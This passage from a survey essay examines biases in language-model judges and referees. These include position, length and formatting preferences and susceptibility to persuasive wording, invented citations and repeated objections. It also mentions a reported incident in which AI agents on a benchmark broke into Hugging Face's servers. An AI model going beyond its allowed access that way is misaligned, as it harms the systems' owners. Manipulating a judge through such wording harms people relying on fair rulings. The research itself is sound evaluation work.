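Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always give the same verdict when rerun, but they have the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. A judge that always picks the first answer would also be perfectly consistent, so rerunning a judge with the answers in the same order cannot reveal this bias. MiniMax M2.7 resembles Judge Q. It flips about as often as Qwen 3 8B, but its flips mostly cancel out.

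The two position measures are inconsistent for some judges. Only flipped pairs can move the first-position rate away from one half, and without ties they can move it by at most half the flip rate. The reported bias exceeds this limit for nine of the 17 judges. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate of 18.9 per cent, for example, allows a bias of at most 0.095, but its reported bias is 0.192. Norman and colleagues may have reported the gap between first-position and second-position wins, which is twice the measure they define. In that case, Qwen 3 8B picks the answer in its favoured position about 60 per cent of the time, not 69. Alternatively, they may have counted ties as losses for the first answer, in which case part of the reported bias only reflects how often a judge calls a tie.

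Shi and colleagues found that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Norman and colleagues' flip rates fit this finding. The average rises from 9.9 per cent on MT-Bench to 17.3 per cent on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flip less on JudgeBench, and are also the two judges that most often identify the correct answer there. How close two answers seem to a judge therefore depends partly on what the judge knows.

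A judge with little position bias on one task can have a lot on another. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on summaries of news articles. Swapping the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 comparisons. In 794 of them the model picked the summary shown second both times, and in only one did it pick the summary shown first both times. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of just 0.041 for the same model on chatbot answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to name a winner for each of 1,200 pairs of summaries. GPT-OSS-120B changed its choice when the order was swapped on 24 per cent of the pairs, compared with 5 per cent on MT-Bench. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its choice on 53 per cent of the summary pairs, and choosing at random would give 50 per cent.

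Letting judges call a tie lowers the flip rate but can hide position bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of identical answers and found almost no position bias, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But identical texts are easy to detect, so a judge can call a tie. Soumik also ran 400 MT-Bench comparisons in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Under this rule, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4 to 21 per cent, so roughly one verdict in six depended on the order or on chance.

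The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair of answers in both orders, but the results depend on how disagreements between the two orders are scored. Soumik's rule, which counts them as ties, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with MT-Bench voters from 63.5 to 68.2 per cent. The same rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73 to 62 per cent on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is always better and a tie is therefore always wrong.

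People have order preferences too, as studies cited in *JudgeLM* (2023) found, but none of the studies above measured those preferences on the same pairs the models judged. If voters see the answers in random order, their order preferences mostly cancel out, but a model's preference still lowers its agreement with them.

### Length

AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, used a model judge to count how often a chatbot's answers beat those of a fixed baseline. Developers could raise their chatbot's score just by making its answers longer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

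log-odds of a win = chatbot term + instruction term + length-difference term

Setting the length term to zero gives the win rate the chatbot would have if both answers were equally long. For example, a 60 per cent win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If length contributes 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53 per cent.

According to *RainbowPO* (2024), correcting AlpacaEval's ranking for answer length raised its Spearman correlation with the public's ranking on Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. The public may also prefer long answers, but the judge's preference for them must have been stronger. If the two preferences had been equally strong, correcting only AlpacaEval's ranking should have made the rankings less alike.

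Norman and colleagues looked for length bias by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become much smaller, but warn that they used only one prompt and that another might give a different result.

A correlation near zero doesn't show that a judge ignores length. Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge that recognises quality should usually have a positive correlation. A judge could also favour padding on some questions and penalise it on others, and the two effects would cancel out. A judge's correlation should therefore match the correlation for human voters on the same pairs, which Norman and colleagues don't report.

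The correlations are also suspiciously small. For a judge with no length preference, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction over 2,391 comparisons, but these average 0.003. They could all be small by luck, because the judges share the same comparisons and their chance errors may be alike. But the calculation may have cancelled real effects. This would happen if it pooled both orders of each pair and reversed the sign of the length difference, but not of the verdict, when the answers swapped places.

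Soumik tested length more directly. A model wrote short answers to 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and then expanded them to an average of 178 words without adding new facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share on which it picked the shorter one. All five judges were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested:

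| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) | The same, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

Judges with almost no correlation can therefore still strongly prefer padded answers. The prompt also affects this preference, as GPT-4o had no clear preference under a plain prompt but favoured longer answers when Soumik told it to reason step by step first.

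In another 25 pairs, one answer was a complete text and the other was the same text cut to about 40 per cent of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time, so they do detect when length adds something.

However, the padding test has two weaknesses. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, so the longer answer was the original, which had no padding. Also, nobody asked people which answers they preferred, and some readers might like 178 words better than 64.

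### Markdown and prose

Soumik also gave the judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and one in plain prose. Each pair appeared in both orders, so any position preference cancelled out. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

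Markdown may simply be easier to read, so Soumik and two other people compared 30 of the pairs. One of the others picked "Response 1" every time, so Soumik excluded that person's answers, which left Soumik and one other annotator.

| | Chose markdown | Gap from the two annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 63% | – |
| Annotator B | 50% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +33 points |
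| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | +27 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | +17 points |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −3 points |

The two annotators agreed on 53 per cent of the pairs, when their overall rates of choosing each format would produce 50 per cent agreement by chance. People seem to choose between the two formats almost at random. Four of the five judges had a clear preference that these annotators did not share, although two people are too few to establish what readers in general prefer.

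A gap of 40 points does not necessarily lower agreement on individual pairs. If 57 per cent of people prefer markdown on every pair, a judge that always chooses it agrees with a random person more often than a judge that chooses it 57 per cent of the time. The model that always asked for a roll did best on the wet wall for the same reason. The bias does change the win rates, because a chatbot that writes in markdown would win 57 per cent of its comparisons with people as judges but all of them with this judge.

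The preference for markdown also varies with the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics (+1.00 each), but scored +0.25 and 0.00 for creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). A numbered list may help someone follow a calculation, so people's preferences could vary by topic too, but 30 pairs are too few to check.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, although it increased some judges' preference for length. Better agreement with people doesn't necessarily mean less bias. A prompt that combined reasoning, a scoring rubric and showing the answers in both orders raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with MT-Bench voters from 58 to 69.5 per cent, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, to 0.73. A more reliable remedy is to put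 all texts into the same format before judging them.

### Self-preference

A model may also favour text that it wrote. Zheng and colleagues suspected this in 2023 but had too little data to tell. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that later studies found this preference. One proposed explanation is that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict. If so, they would also favour other writing that resembles their own, including text by people.

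Self-preference is harder to isolate than position or format, because two models' answers usually differ in quality as well as in origin. Soumik had the models write answers to the same questions and checked whether judges favoured their own family's, but notes that a judge that did so might be picking the better answer. A fairer test would have people judge the same pairs, and count as self-preference only the wins a judge gives its own family beyond those that people give it. For referees, self-preference matters most in simulations where one model both writes the characters' actions and rules on them.

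### A shared catalogue of biases

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested 15 judges on nine biases from CALM, an existing catalogue of judge biases, and added three new tests. Seven of the judges were ordinary language models, five of them from 2026. The other eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. That format would suit a referee with a fixed list of verdicts, and these models cost far less to run.

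Each test swaps the answers or adds a cue to the prompt or to one of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues also sent every original prompt twice to find each judge's noise floor, the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is repeated. The excess is the share of verdicts that change in a test minus this noise floor. For example, swapping the answers changed about 15 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts and repeating the prompt changed 9, so the excess is 6. The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts for some of the tests.

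| Change | GPT-4o (2024) | Five language models of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |

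On these questions, the order of the options hardly affects the 2026 language models, but it affects all the typed decision models, even though the prompt instructs every judge to ignore it. Running a typed decision model on both orders and averaging its probabilities removes this bias.

The 2026 language models still have a length bias, but it now works against padded answers. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, the models' median accuracy fell from 97 to 85 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers in this test. CALM pads only the worse answer, so the newer models' bias against padding helps them choose correctly, and they seem to have no length bias on that test.

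Tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered the median accuracy of the 2026 language models from 97 to 30 per cent. However, both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which an emotional rewrite may well reduce. Some of the changed verdicts could therefore reflect good judgement, as could marking down an answer for an invented citation.

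Lukassen and colleagues collected no human verdicts on the altered answers, so their results show how sensitive the judges are to the changes, but not how far the judges differ from people. A second model is a poor substitute for human verdicts. When a typed decision model changed its verdict on a prompt, a 2026 language model also did so 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when the typed model kept its verdict. The typed models' own probabilities are a better guide to which verdicts will change. In most of the tests, these models changed 30 per cent of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those above 0.9. This again suggests that irrelevant features matter most in borderline cases.

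### Ruling on one action at a time

When a referee rules on a single action, there is no second answer, so the order of answers can't affect the ruling. Order could matter when players oppose each other, because the plan that comes first might have an advantage. The model at the Army War College was given two teams' plans together, and the control in Snow Globe combines the plans of all the players. Researchers could easily check for this effect by swapping the plans, but none of the studies discussed here has done so.

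The order in which possible scores are listed can affect a judge's choice even when it assesses only one text. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score single texts from 1 to 5 using a list that described each score. They rearranged the list in ten ways so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20 per cent of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31 per cent of the time and the first 12 per cent, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28 per cent of the time and the last 17 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference for any position.

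Xu and colleagues also tried scales with only two options, which are the closest to a choice between allowing and refusing an action. Their figures imply that the judges chose their favoured position between 52 and 59 per cent of the time. If a referee at the upper end of this range would allow half of all actions without any order effect, it would allow about 59 per cent with "allow" in its favoured position and 41 per cent with "refuse" there. A game normally uses the same prompt throughout, so players would see a lenient or harsh referee and would not suspect that the order of the options was responsible.

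The order of the criteria can also affect scores. When Xu and colleagues had the models score several qualities of a text at once, moving a quality up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale. A referee's judgment might also depend on the order in which it is asked whether an action is uncertain, whether failure would matter and whether the action is routine.

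Telling the models to ignore the order of the scores made almost no difference. Adding worked examples of both ends of the scale reduced the preference by about a third. Averaging over different orders worked best. Three orders gave 70 per cent of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave, and five gave 87 per cent. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8 per cent. The improvement was clear mainly for strongly biased judges. A referee that has to return one verdict could take the majority verdict from three orders, which triples the number of model calls per ruling.

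These results come from open-weight models scoring stories, summaries and chatbot answers, and do not cover game rulings or the strongest current models. People may also be sensitive to the order of options. If human referees see the list in the same fixed order as the model and favour the same position, agreement between them will look better than it should. Shuffling the list for both avoids this.

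The effect of argument order is untested. In a matrix game, the umpire reads reasons for and against an outcome, and the last one might carry extra weight. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* cites work showing that language models make the best use of information at the beginning and end of a long text, so a model might also neglect a ruling from the middle of a long game. These effects would be separate from the random variation between repeat runs. Researchers could test for the first by shuffling the arguments. Earlier rulings have a natural order, so researchers could test for the second by replaying the same action with an important ruling placed early, in the middle or late in the record.

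The effects of length and format on single rulings are also untested in games, and Lukassen and colleagues tested only pairwise comparisons. Format is easy to control because the software can convert every action to plain text before the referee sees it. Length is harder to control because extra detail sometimes justifies a better ruling. For example, the referee has a reason to lower the difficulty if a player explains how they will anchor a rope, but not if they only describe the moonlight. A useful test would add pure description to some actions and relevant detail to others, then have both human referees and the model set a difficulty for every version. The model would have a length bias relative to people if the added description changed its difficulty levels more than theirs.

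## How a player's wording changes the ruling

A player can change how an action sounds without changing the action. The climber at the wet wall might mention growing up climbing cliffs, or explain why damp stone gives a better grip. Either remark might persuade a referee not to ask for a roll, even though the wall is just as wet. Chen and colleagues measured how often this works on language models.

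Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) wrote scenarios for the horror game Call of Cthulhu, covering 16 skills in four settings. Each scenario has a description of the facts and four versions of what the player says. In one set in ancient China, heavy rain has made a tiled roof slick, and a wide gap above a rocky courtyard separates the player from a teahouse balcony. The table summarizes the four versions and shows how often the 22 models tested waived a required roll for each type of wording.

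| Wording | What the player says | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | I'll take a run-up and try to make the jump | 3.6% | 0.1% | 12.4% |
| Authoritative | I'm an imperial scout, and rooftop chases like this are easy for me | 9.6% | 0.9% | 25.6% |
| Pseudo-logical | Rain creates surface tension, so with my feet at 45 degrees I'll jump twice as far | 17.1% | 3.0% | 43.1% |
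| Risk-omitting | "I successfully run and leap across the gap to the balcony" | 6.8% | 1.4% | 16.2% |

The correct verdict is a roll in all four cases, because the player's wording doesn't change how slippery the roof is. The prompt told the models to treat the description as objective reality and to ask for a roll only if it implied meaningful risk or difficulty. Experienced human game masters checked the labels. Each of the 1,152 risky scenarios and 192 routine ones, which needed no roll, was written in four wordings, for a total of 5,376 samples. The table covers only the risky scenarios.

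Compared with the neutral wording, pseudo-logic added 13 percentage points to the average rate of waived rolls, claims of expertise added 6, and leaving out the risk added 3. The average over all four wordings is 9.3 per cent, and about two-fifths of that would remain if every player used the neutral wording. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining errors come from ambiguous scenarios or labels.

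Pseudo-logic was the most effective wording against 17 of the models, and claims of expertise against the other five. Claude Haiku 4.5 waived 0.7 per cent of rolls under neutral wording and 18.9 per cent when the player claimed expertise. The same claim made Gemini 3 Flash slightly stricter, lowering its rate from 4.2 to 2.2 per cent. In Call of Cthulhu, a character's skill score already gives an expert better odds on the roll, so expertise is no reason to skip it.

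The prompt also allowed the models to rule that an impossible action fails automatically, so a waived roll does not always mean that the player succeeded. The failure rates measure only whether the model asked for a roll. A model that considered the surface-tension jump absurd could have ruled that the player falls into the courtyard, and this would count as the same error as ruling that the player lands on the balcony. Chen and colleagues describe the errors as unearned successes, and most of them probably are. The pseudo-logical figure is the most likely to include some automatic failures.

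### Newer and reasoning models

| Model | Neutral | Authoritative | Pseudo-logical | All four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% | 24.7% | 32.1% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 13.3% | 27.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 19.0% | 43.1% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7% | 5.2% | 19.5% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 17.3% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
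| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 12.4% | 25.6% | 23.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.1% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (reasoning) | 5.6% | 14.2% | 19.5% | 12.7% |

Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.4 did worse than both older GPT models in the table, but GPT-5.5 did much better. Claude Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate in its family, but it beat Sonnet 4.5 by only about 16 rulings out of 4,608, which could easily be chance. The differences between companies are larger and harder to explain. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best of all 22 models, though it was not its maker's strongest.

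Chen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning offers no consistent advantage, since the two models they classed as reasoning models both waived many rolls. In the Qwen pair, though, wording affected the reasoning version less. It waived far more rolls than the other version under neutral wording but slightly fewer under pseudo-logic, so switching to pseudo-logic raised its rate by 14 points, compared with 22 for the other version. The comparison is also less clear because some of the "standard" models probably reasoned too. GPT-5 took an average of 16 seconds per ruling and Qwen3.7-Max took 23, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took 14.

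### A referee that always demands a roll

Six in seven of the samples require a roll, so a referee that always demanded one would be wrong on only 14.3 per cent of them. Four of the 22 models had higher error rates: GPT-5.4 (18.2 per cent), DeepSeek-R1 (16.5), GPT-4.1 (15.4) and GPT-5, which made three more errors than this referee would.

Kappa gives a fairer comparison, as long as it covers the routine scenarios as well as the risky ones. These are the verdicts of the average model:

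| | Model demands a roll | Model waives the roll |
|---|---|---|
| Roll required | 4,181 | 427 |
| No roll needed | 1 | 767 |

Observed agreement is 0.920. A roll is required in 85.7 per cent of the labels and 77.8 per cent of the model's rulings, so chance agreement is 0.857 × 0.778 + 0.143 × 0.222 = 0.698. Kappa is therefore (0.920 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698), or 0.74. Kappa is 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.91 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The referee that always requires a roll has a kappa of 0, so even GPT-5.4 distinguishes risky actions from routine ones better than this referee does.

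The ranking by error rate depends heavily on the mix of actions. If half the actions were routine, always demanding a roll would be wrong 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for GPT-5.4 and about 5 per cent for the average model. Players do many routine things, such as opening unlocked doors, so the models would probably compare better in a real game than they do on the benchmark. Still, 92 per cent accuracy on this benchmark is less impressive than it sounds.

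The errors are almost all in one direction. The average model waived 9.3 per cent of required rolls but demanded a roll for only 0.08 per cent of routine actions, which is 14 needless rolls in nearly 17,000 rulings across all models. Chen and colleagues see this as a systematic bias toward leniency. However, their routine scenarios were very easy, because they were written to contain no obstacle, opponent or hazard, and none of the wordings was meant to make a safe action sound dangerous. A player who described "inching along" a wide, dry pavement might get a needless roll. Models are also stricter than people on some tasks and more lenient on others.

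### The writers of the scenarios

The results depend even more on which model wrote the text. On average, models waived 17.0 per cent of required rolls in Gemini's scenarios and 2.1 per cent in GPT-5.4's. If GPT-5.4 had written the whole benchmark, wording would have appeared to matter very little.

Part of the gap comes from the scenarios, because each writer also made up its own facts. Even under neutral wording, models waived 6.7 per cent of the rolls in Gemini's scenarios and 0.3 per cent in GPT-5.4's. But the averages imply that the other three wordings raised these rates to about 20 and 3 per cent, so either Gemini's persuasion was also more effective or its scenarios were closer to the borderline, where persuasion can more easily change the ruling. Length doesn't explain Gemini's success, since Claude's pseudo-logical statements were nearly twice as long, yet models waived fewer rolls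 in response to Claude's texts. Claude favoured words such as "biomechanically", while Gemini built its arguments from physical details. After allowing for the strength of each writer, Chen and colleagues found no sign that models were especially vulnerable to text from their own family.

None of these texts came from human players, who can adapt when a referee rejects an action. Berlaimont and colleagues used a model to screen players' actions in their automated game, which nine experienced players tried. All nine had at least one action rejected, and six found the checks easy or fairly easy to get around. The models were older and smaller than most in the Call of Cthulhu test, and the players judged the system by impression.

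The benchmark also leaves out actions that use social skills, where wording should matter most. When a player tries to talk a guard into opening a gate, what the player says is part of the action, and a good argument may deserve an easier roll or no roll at all. Such an action has no single neutral wording, so testing it would need a different design.

### Plausible explanations and repeated objections

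Pseudo-logic resembles the explanations often given with answers, which also sway model judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. On average, the judges rejected 42 per cent of wrong answers when no explanation was given, and 30 per cent of the same answers when a plausible one was added. Their rejection rate for correct answers also fell, from 23 per cent to 13.

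The explanations therefore made the judges more likely to accept any answer, but did not clearly change how well they could tell right from wrong. This matters because a uniformly lenient referee is easier to correct than one that confuses safe actions with dangerous ones. The Call of Cthulhu results can't show whether pseudo-logic causes uniform leniency or this kind of confusion. The models already waived nearly every roll in the routine scenarios, so persuasion could hardly make them more lenient there.

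Cai and colleagues also tried 41 deliberate persuasion techniques, including threats, which on average did no better than a plain explanation. An explanation borrowed from a different question backfired badly, which suggests that the text has to support the particular answer. Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On easy questions, which they answered correctly 93 per cent of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 per cent. Telling the judges to be conservative helped on average but had almost no effect on some.

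Players also argue after a ruling. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested a similar situation on 15 court cases that had divided human judges. Each model first decided a case without arguments. It was then given an argument for the other side, either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to its own decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the opposite decision in 11 to 18 per cent of trials with a fresh prompt, depending on its reasoning budget, but in 55 to 66 per cent when the argument came as a reply. GPT-5.1 changed its decision less often in reply to a user than in a fresh prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely changed its decision with either format.

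Changing a decision on a hard case is not necessarily an error. Suttle and Lillis point out that a good judge must be open to persuasion, but not so open that the better advocate always wins. But the argument was the same in both conditions, so most of Claude's reversals in conversation seem to come from the exchange with the user rather than the argument's merits. A game that used such a model could resubmit the action in a fresh prompt that includes the player's new argument, instead of letting the player dispute the ruling in the chat.

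### Whether people would be swayed too

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the four wordings also influence human game masters. Each scenario keeps the same label however the player words the action, so the failure rates measure how well models follow the rule. If surface tension misleads human game masters just as often, a model that waives those rolls agrees with them even though both are wrong.

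People give some credit to irrelevant science. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues asked 430 people online to rate explanations of psychological findings, some of which included a superfluous sentence about brain scans. The sentence raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and experts gave lower ratings to bad explanations that included it. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect on laypeople. By analogy, a game master who knows some physics might be less likely than a novice to be persuaded by the rooftop argument, but long experience of running games may not help in the same way.

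A confident tone also affects people. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers in assertive and cautious styles, and compared the factual errors that crowdworkers reported with those that the three researchers found. The crowdworkers missed more of the errors in assertive answers. Because the crowdworkers were not specialists, this result may overstate how much a claim of expertise would influence an experienced referee.

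Studies of experienced sports referees have produced mixed results. *The Moral Gatekeeper* describes an experiment in which 38 soccer referees watched the same clips, and half of them read beforehand that one team was aggressive. Those referees called no more fouls than the others but gave more yellow and red cards. The Call of Cthulhu test would miss this kind of effect on severity because it recorded only whether a roll was needed. Research cited in *Referee Bias in Professional Football* indicates that a player's cry can lead a referee to punish the offender more harshly. By contrast, *Searching for Judgment Biases Among Elite Basketball Referees* found no significant effect of players' reputations on rulings in 250 possible offensive fouls. The two players' reputations differed greatly in only 54 of those cases, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

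Few studies compare people and models directly. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, a kappa of only 0.12. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them last. Because the graduates were predicting what would persuade someone else, the study did not measure whether the arguments persuaded them.

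People and models may also respond to different appeals. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that sympathy for a defendant influenced human judges but not the models, and *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) found that emotional statements could backfire with model jurors. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested appeals added to wrong mathematics solutions. A plea for pity raised the average score in 7 of 24 combinations of model and test set, while a claim that an expert had checked the work raised it in 18, by an average of only 2.5 per cent. Not every sign of authority works, however. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), adding references to answers did not make GPT-4o-mini favour them. A desperate plea might therefore sway a human game master more than a model, while a false claim of expert approval might work better on the model.

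Researchers could test this by giving the Call of Cthulhu scenarios to human game masters. Each game master should see only one wording of any scenario, because seeing all four would reveal the purpose of the test. Researchers could then compare how much each wording raises the rate of waived rolls above the neutral version for people and for models. If pseudo-logic adds 13 points for the models but only 2 for people, a clever player will notice when a model replaces a human game master. Players won't notice a difference if it adds 13 points for both, but the models will still break the rule just as often.

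## How much discretion the referee has, and how often it contradicts itself

A player's argument can change a ruling only if the referee is free to act on it. Wargame designers control that freedom by choosing rigid, semi-rigid or free adjudication. A rigid rule might set a difficulty of 15 for climbing any wet wall. A semi-rigid referee could start from 15 and lower it to 12 because the climber has a rope, and a free referee would choose a number without a table.

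*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) compares rigid, free and semi-rigid adjudication. Rigid adjudication is fast and can work without a referee. Free adjudication can handle actions that the rules never anticipated, but it takes a lot of work, and the referees' opinions and biases can affect the results. Semi-rigid adjudication combines the strengths of both but can be the slowest, because the referees have to apply the rules and also think about the results.

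Rigid rules always give consistent rulings, but the rulings can be wrong. In an appendix to *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College recalls a student wargame that used a computer simulation to settle moves. The students commanding the American side's aircraft kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the program rated these aircraft as only 25 per cent effective at night, because someone had written that part before night-vision equipment existed.

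Another method, estimative probability, combines a group's estimates. Epstein describes the version Tom Mouat recommends for analytical games, in which everyone estimates the action's chance of success independently and they all reveal their estimates at once. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the median becomes the official chance, which limits the effect of extreme estimates. If five people say 30, 40, 40, 50 and 95 per cent, the median is 40 but the average is 51. The umpire also records the spread, because disagreement among the participants is informative.

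### What umpires report about their own consistency

Practitioners admit that human umpires are inconsistent. *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), a presentation from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), warns that quick rulings in matrix games can lead to "significant variation" in how adjudicators treat similar actions, both between games and within one. It also warns that estimative probability can reinforce group-think. Dstl responded with Contested, a matrix game with rigid adjudication, in which a booklet lists each action's chance of success and possible effects.

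*War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the Naval War College's wargames. Pellegrino argued that experts who rule freely still follow internal rules, built from personal experience that varies dramatically from one expert to another. The experts also work under great time pressure. In one large game, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. Adjudicators may have about two hours, and sorting the orders can take a third of that time.

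At the same forum, Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate School said that a panel of experts can wreck a game's schedule if it can't agree quickly, and that rulings by consensus need a strong facilitator to stop the loudest member from dominating. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that designers are wrong to treat adjudicators as impartial controllers, because adjudicators are really the dominant players.

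Rubel describes a failure called the hand wave, in which umpires allow something that breaks the rules or the laws of physics because they haven't worked through the details. For example, they might assume that a brigade of marines can collect its equipment at sea, which nobody has shown to be possible. Rubel proposes that umpires record the major assumptions behind their rulings so that analysts can later decide which results to trust.

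None of these accounts measures how often two umpires agree, or how often one umpire would repeat a ruling, and reliable figures are hard to find. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 between senior strategists, but the strategists were annotating campaign plans, not ruling on moves. Some of the paper's other claims are also hard to believe, including a training run that would have gone through its entire text collection about a thousand times. We know that human umpires vary, but not whether they vary more or less than models do.

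### Replaying 378 actions with the dice held fixed

Epstein's experiment, published in October 2026, measures how the method of adjudication affects a model's consistency. It uses an exercise based on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the AI lab, the investigators and a regulator, follow a fixed script over six one-month turns. The exercise has three versions, which differ in what counts as evidence of the agents' intentions. Each version ran with three sets of dice rolls, for a total of nine games of 42 actions each, or 378 actions.

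Each action comes with the player's claimed chance of success and a list of points for and against it. Under the rigid method, a formula turns the claimed chance into a difficulty:

difficulty = (100 − claimed percentage) / 5 + 1, rounded and kept between 1 and 20

The modifier is the number of points for the action minus the number against, limited to between −3 and +3, plus any adjustment for the player's resources. As in Dungeons & Dragons, the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty.

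In one example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance, so the difficulty is 40 / 5 + 1 = 9. The die shows 10 and the modifier is +2, for a total of 12, so the action succeeds. Epstein gave the same action to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it set the numbers freely. It set a difficulty of 12 and no modifier, so the same roll failed.

The two rulings differ by more than this one outcome suggests. Under the rule, the action succeeds on a 7 or higher, a 70 per cent chance. Gemini required a 12 or higher, a 45 per cent chance. The outcomes differ only if the die shows 7 to 11, which happens on a quarter of rolls. In general, when two rulings use the same roll, the probability that their outcomes differ equals the difference between their chances of success.

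In Epstein's results, when the two judges set their own numbers, replacing one with the other moved an action's chance of success by an average of 20 percentage points and changed 17.5 per cent of outcomes. Agreement on outcomes with shared dice will therefore look higher than agreement on the rulings. A judge that agrees with the rule on 90 per cent of outcomes may have set different odds for most of the actions, so these figures are not comparable with those from studies that compare verdicts directly.

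Four methods ruled on the same actions and rolls:

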